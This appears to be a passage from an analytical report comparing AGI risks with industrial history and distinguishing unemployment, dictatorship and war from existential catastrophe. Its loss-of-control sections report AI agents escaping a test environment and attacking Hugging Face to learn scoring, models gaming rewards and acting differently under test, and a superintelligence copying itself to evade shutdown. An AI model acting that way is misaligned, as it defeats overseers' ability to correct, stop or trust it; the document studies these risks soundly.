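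By 1914 both Germany and the United States had overtaken Britain in steel production. Britain fought two world wars against Germany, with the United States on its side in both, so losing an industrial lead doesn't cause war by itself. Britain and the United States settled their disputes in Latin America peacefully around 1900, while Germany built a battle fleet close to Britain's coast. Industry made the wars far deadlier. The First World War killed about 10 million soldiers, and the Second killed at least 60 million people, most of them civilians.

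The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from industrial revolutions by spreading new technology throughout their economies than by being first to dominate an important new industry and keeping the profits, which is the usual explanation. Around 1900 German companies led the world in chemicals and made most of its synthetic dyes. American companies were behind in chemistry, but they used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, helped by the many ordinary mechanical engineers the country trained, and America became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States put computers to use more widely, and Japan never overtook it.

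Steam power fits Ding's argument well. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.41 points in 1850–70, nearly a century after the patent, so a rival that had stolen Watt's design in 1770 would have gained very little from it for decades.

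If AGI spread at this speed, the country that built it first would get only a modest head start, and its rivals would have little reason to start a preventive war. But Ding's theory is about economic power, and some weapons matter long before the technology behind them has spread through an economy. The United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1945, but they still frightened the Soviet Union. In Ding's theory, engineers also play a central part in spreading a technology, and AGI could do much of their work. A country with few engineers but plenty of chips might then catch up quickly, or a leader might pull away faster than any country has before.

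### How far the comparison goes

Earlier machines left a lot of work that only people could do. A labourer who lost his winter threshing could look for work in a mill, and the pause in wage growth that Allen describes ended because there were eventually enough machines to make workers valuable again. If AI and robots could do nearly everything, people who lost their jobs would have no comparable work to move into. The rise in wages after 1840, though reassuring, is therefore the part of this history least likely to happen again.

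Earlier changes also took generations. Luther's revolt began 67 years after Gutenberg's press, and the Swing riots began 44 years after the first threshing machine. Slow change is usually easier to absorb, but speed could also help. If a period like the 60 lean years in Allen's figures lasted only ten, most of the people who suffered would live to see any improvement that followed. Governments probably couldn't speed up as much. Most farm labourers couldn't vote until 1884, 54 years after the riots.

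O'Connor points out that countries now start with institutions that nineteenth-century workers had to win. Britain in 1830 had some poor relief but no welfare state, and most adults could not vote. Angry Americans in 2026 could vote against candidates instead of burning barns. This is a good reason to expect less violence in rich democracies than in early industrial Britain, but little reassurance about dictatorships. The great powers of 1914 also had no nuclear weapons, so their willingness to fight is weak evidence about what the United States and China would do.

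A deeper problem is that writers looking for a precedent for AGI choose from a short list of events that people remember because they were dramatic: the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. Hardly anyone cites container shipping, which ended most dock work without causing a revolution. China had printing for centuries before Gutenberg but did not have a Reformation. A fair test would start with a list of major technologies, chosen without regard to what followed them, and then count how many led to prosperity or war.

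Such a test would also have to allow for how common war was anyway. If 90% of all 50-year periods in Europe before 1945 contained a major war, three periods chosen at random would all contain one 73% of the time, even if technology had no effect on war. Finding war in all three famous cases is therefore very weak evidence that new technology causes war.

The studies by Rubin, Dittmar, and Caprettini and Voth largely avoid this problem, because they compare hundreds or thousands of places, most of them not famous. But they can measure only the difference between places that had a technology and places that didn't. AGI could reach every office with an internet connection within months. If every English parish had bought its threshing machines in the same winter, far more labourers would have been looking for the same jobs in the towns, and nobody can work out from the parish records how many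 riots there would have been.

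## How these outcomes differ from human extinction

Mass unemployment, dictatorship and even nuclear war would probably leave people alive to rebuild. Many people who worry about AGI fear a worse outcome, in which nobody survives or the survivors can never recover. People often confuse the two kinds of outcome, partly because the same race to build AGI could lead to either.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

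The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into human extinction and two kinds that humans survive: a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form.

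Permanence is a hard condition to meet. The EA Forum's entry on the subject counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible. A collapse the world could recover from is a global catastrophe. Ord told Fitch in an interview about the book that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A worldwide dictatorship that fell after 1,000 years would take up a thousandth of that time. It would still count as recoverable, even though it would blight the lives of more than thirty generations.

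Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on some cases. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the term means, and asks whether to define it by lost potential or lost expected value. If a dictatorship cut the chance of a good long-term future from 80% to 8%, the potential would survive, because a good future would still be possible, but nine-tenths of the expected value would be lost. Bostrom's definition also covers intelligent life in general, so it might not count the replacement of people by thriving AIs as a catastrophe, though most people presumably would.

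### Four tests

Four questions help separate these outcomes from human extinction: whether AI has to act against its makers' wishes, whether people survive, whether the survivors can recover, and what would help.

| Outcome | Must AI defy its makers? | Do people survive? | Can they recover? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | No | Yes | Yes, while they can still force a change of policy | Income support and a share in the machines |
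| Dictatorship in one country | No | Mostly | Usually, though it may take decades | Elections, courts, and AI that refuses illegal orders |
| Permanent worldwide dictatorship | No | Possibly everyone | No | Stopping any group from getting sole control of the best AI |
| Nuclear war | No | Some or most | Probably, over generations | Deterrence, diplomacy and arms control |
| AI takeover | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | Research on controlling AI, testing, and limits on its development |

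Unlike human extinction, these outcomes could happen even if AI always does what it is told. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that even perfectly loyal AGI would threaten jobs, concentrate power and raise the risk of war. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb don't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI, which is a permitted use. Better control of AI could even make some of these outcomes worse, because a dictator would much rather have an AI that always obeys than one that sometimes refuses.

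Nuclear war is the deadliest outcome that obedient AI could help to cause. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That would leave roughly 3 billion people, about as many as were alive in 1960. Recovery seems likely because they would still have libraries, tools and scrap metal. But this is untested, and Ord doesn't rule out a permanent return to foraging.

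A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Ord calls this "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime controls the whole planet and people live extremely constrained lives. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the people or the army revolted, or a foreign power won a war. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, surveillance could prevent revolts, and AI could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after their death.

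Even so, "permanent" is a very high standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%. No government has come close to that, but past governments may be a poor guide because none of them had AGI.

### How people could lose control of AI

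Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. Rendall and colleagues explain several ways this could begin. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, but the rewards only roughly match what developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Developers also can't easily tell why a system behaves well. An AI whose goal is to help people may act exactly like one whose goal is a high score, until the second finds a way to get the score without helping. Testing provides less assurance than it used to, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

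An AI could be dangerous without hating people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two claims behind many takeover scenarios: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without anyone switching the system off. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might turn it off and their bodies contain useful atoms.

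Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not count on shutting down a superintelligence, because it would foresee the attempt and could copy itself to other computers or persuade someone to leave it running. This is convincing for a superintelligence that already has outside access, but less so for the weaker systems that would come first, which people would have some time to study and restrain.

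Whether advanced AI would seek power is still uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The evidence has grown since then. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They weren't trying to rule anyone, but they did escape an environment that OpenAI thought confined them.

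### How a race or a war raises the risk

Developers racing to build AGI can gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one loses control of its AI. If ten projects each have an independent 3% chance of losing control, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete today, but the count shows how hard it would be to rely on every developer being careful.

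Sharing safety research would help, even between rivals. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans. Similarly, neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. But some methods for making AI obedient also make it more useful to an army, so governments won't want to share everything.

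War could raise the risk of extinction without causing extinction directly. Ord calls this a risk factor, and told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of the existential risk this century would disappear if great-power war were impossible. In his book he put the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth would be about one in 60. He put the existential risk from nuclear war itself at one in 1,000. These are one philosopher's guesses, but they imply that war adds to existential risk mainly through what frightened governments would build and risk while preparing for it or fighting it.

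He also names mass unemployment as a possible risk factor. Governments that couldn't support unemployed people might turn to radical policies, and new ideologies might appear, as communism and fascism did in the last century. A country in that state would find it hard to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence.

### When small failures add up

Kasirzadeh thinks most writing about AI and extinction focuses too much on sudden disasters. She calls the risk of a superintelligence taking over "decisive", because a single event settles humanity's future. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller, survivable harms. These harms weaken economies, governments and trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

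Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, political resistance has kept basic incomes too small, and fake videos have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

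A simple calculation shows why small failures could matter so much. If a blackout becomes a disaster only when three independent safeguards fail, and each fails 10% of the time, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. If years of disruption raise each failure rate to 40%, the chance is 6.4%, which is 64 times as high. Each safeguard still works more often than it fails, so someone who inspected them one at a time might not see much cause for alarm. (In practice the failures would be linked, since distrust and unemployment affect all three, which makes the danger worse.)

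Critics object that people have always recovered when civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from COVID. Her scenario is a believable route to a global catastrophe, but it needs some further step to become an existential one, such as a war fought with engineered diseases or a dictatorship that takes control after the collapse.

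The distinction still helps in choosing remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive takeover through central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends many watchdogs in different industries that share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system.

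### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a quieter path, in which people could lose power even if every AI followed its instructions. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people completely without breaking down. If AI did the work and made most of the decisions, these systems would no longer need people, and people would be less able to steer them.

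Nobody has to plan such an outcome. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because its competitors do. A minister lets AI draft laws because it is quicker, and the courts use AI to interpret those laws because they have become too complicated for lawyers. Each choice is sensible, and anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks. If an economy grows by 20% a year while the share of spending that people control halves every five years, then after 20 years the economy is 38 times as large and people control about 6% of it. They have 2.4 times as much to spend as before, so they might well be pleased with how things are going.

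Absolute disempowerment begins when people can't get what they need. If the economy grew 38-fold, the supply of land and energy wouldn't necessarily grow as much. If people and AI systems bid for a fixed amount of land and spent the same share of their budgets on it, people would get about 6% of the land. Food needs land, so it might not become nearly free the way entertainment would.

Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limits the harm they can do, because a movement that starves its members eventually dies out. If AI systems could spread an ideology among themselves, it could do far more damage to people and still survive.

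Taxing the machines to pay everyone an income would relieve poverty, but it would also make people dependent on government, which worries Imas. Kulveit and colleagues add that citizens would lose their economic influence over the state while the state gained influence over them.

Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is similar, but it leaves a small group of people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could lose their influence, because they wouldn't understand what their AI systems were doing on their behalf. This claim needs more support, since most shareholders don't understand the companies they own but still collect dividends and can sell their shares. For people as a whole to lose out, AI systems would need to direct spending toward purposes that no owner had chosen. That could happen if, for instance, the law let AI systems own property or they became very good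 at manipulating their owners, but it seems more likely that a few people would hold great power than that no one would.

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over important institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

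### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out the people who would fight back. The accounts describe many ways in which one problem makes another worse, but very few in which a problem provokes a reaction that slows it down. Jedlička expects organised resistance, like the resistance to power looms and threshing machines, and sees early signs of it in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike.

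Jedlička imagines two hostile camps, "AI-loyalists" whose jobs, savings or close relationships depended on AI, and "anti-AI radicals" who had lost their work or independence. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so a loss of human influence in one country wouldn't automatically become global. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes politics enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. Fear of an AI takeover might prevent one, unlike fear of a bank's collapse, which can cause it.

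The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that surveillance could stop protests early. But November's midterm elections fit Jedlička's view better, because the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly despite their spending.

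If Jedlička is right, some conflict could be a good sign. Strikes or a bitter election might be what keeps people in charge, while a calm country could be one where resistance has become impossible. But he accepts that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger for decades, and that an AI takeover could still happen whatever the public does.

### What experts expect

The largest survey of AI researchers on these questions is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. For one question, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Other questions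 were directly about extinction, and their wording affected the answers.

| What the question asked about | Median probability |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

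The last question describes one way the second outcome could happen, so that scenario can't be more likely than the outcome itself, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different groups answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many researchers didn't have a firm estimate. Both questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected people to survive.

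In the same survey, more than 70% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a similar share said the same of AI making inequality worse. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These researchers evidently considered both the misuse of AI and power-seeking by AI itself worth worrying about.

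A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field helps explain why experts disagree. It asked 111 AI experts about specific arguments and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power. Many experts who reject the case for an AI takeover may therefore not have come across one of its main premises.

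Some warnings have become much more urgent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

An AI takeover isn't the same as human extinction, and Christiano has distinguished between the two. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22%, but the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. "High risk" isn't a number, so it is hard to say how far his view has moved. But in his 2023 estimates, most people dying from these other causes was nearly as likely as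 most people dying from a takeover.

### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

*Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. It said this talk encouraged an arms race between countries and let technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The first complaint is still sound, because officials who think superintelligence would decide everything have a reason to race to build it.

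In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Tech Policy Press, November 2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless. They put the risk of an AI apocalypse close to zero and consider climate change a greater danger, partly because companies racing to build AGI will burn more fossil fuel. They expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030. They hold OpenAI fully responsible for the Hugging Face attack because it trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without enough supervision.

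They are right about OpenAI's responsibility, but holding the company responsible doesn't make its models safe. Their argument about AGI is weaker. They write that nobody knows how to build it, because anyone who knew would have done so already, but the same was true of every invention shortly before it existed. They also conclude that the risks of rapid progress must be tiny because such progress is highly uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify a tiny estimate.

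People who put loss of control first reply that nobody can redistribute wealth after losing control of it. Keep The Future Human points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of America and the Communist Party loses control of China. A government that had lost control couldn't tax datacentres or pay anyone a basic income. But preventing loss of control also depends on government, because only a functioning government can make AI companies take precautions. A country that is already a dictatorship, or is busy with riots, will find this much harder. Kasirzadeh therefore rejects the sharp division between social and existential risks.

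In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

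This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But although a person can take on a new worry without dropping the old ones, a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for unemployment insurance. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what lawmakers do before and after a prominent warning about extinction.

Remedies can also conflict even when the worries behind them are compatible. Outside auditors who check AI for hidden loyalties would help prevent both a coup and a takeover by AI, and a slower race to build advanced AI would help prevent nearly every outcome in the table. But if a government gave one agency sole control of advanced AI, an accident in a careless laboratory would become less likely, while whoever ran the agency could more easily become a dictator.
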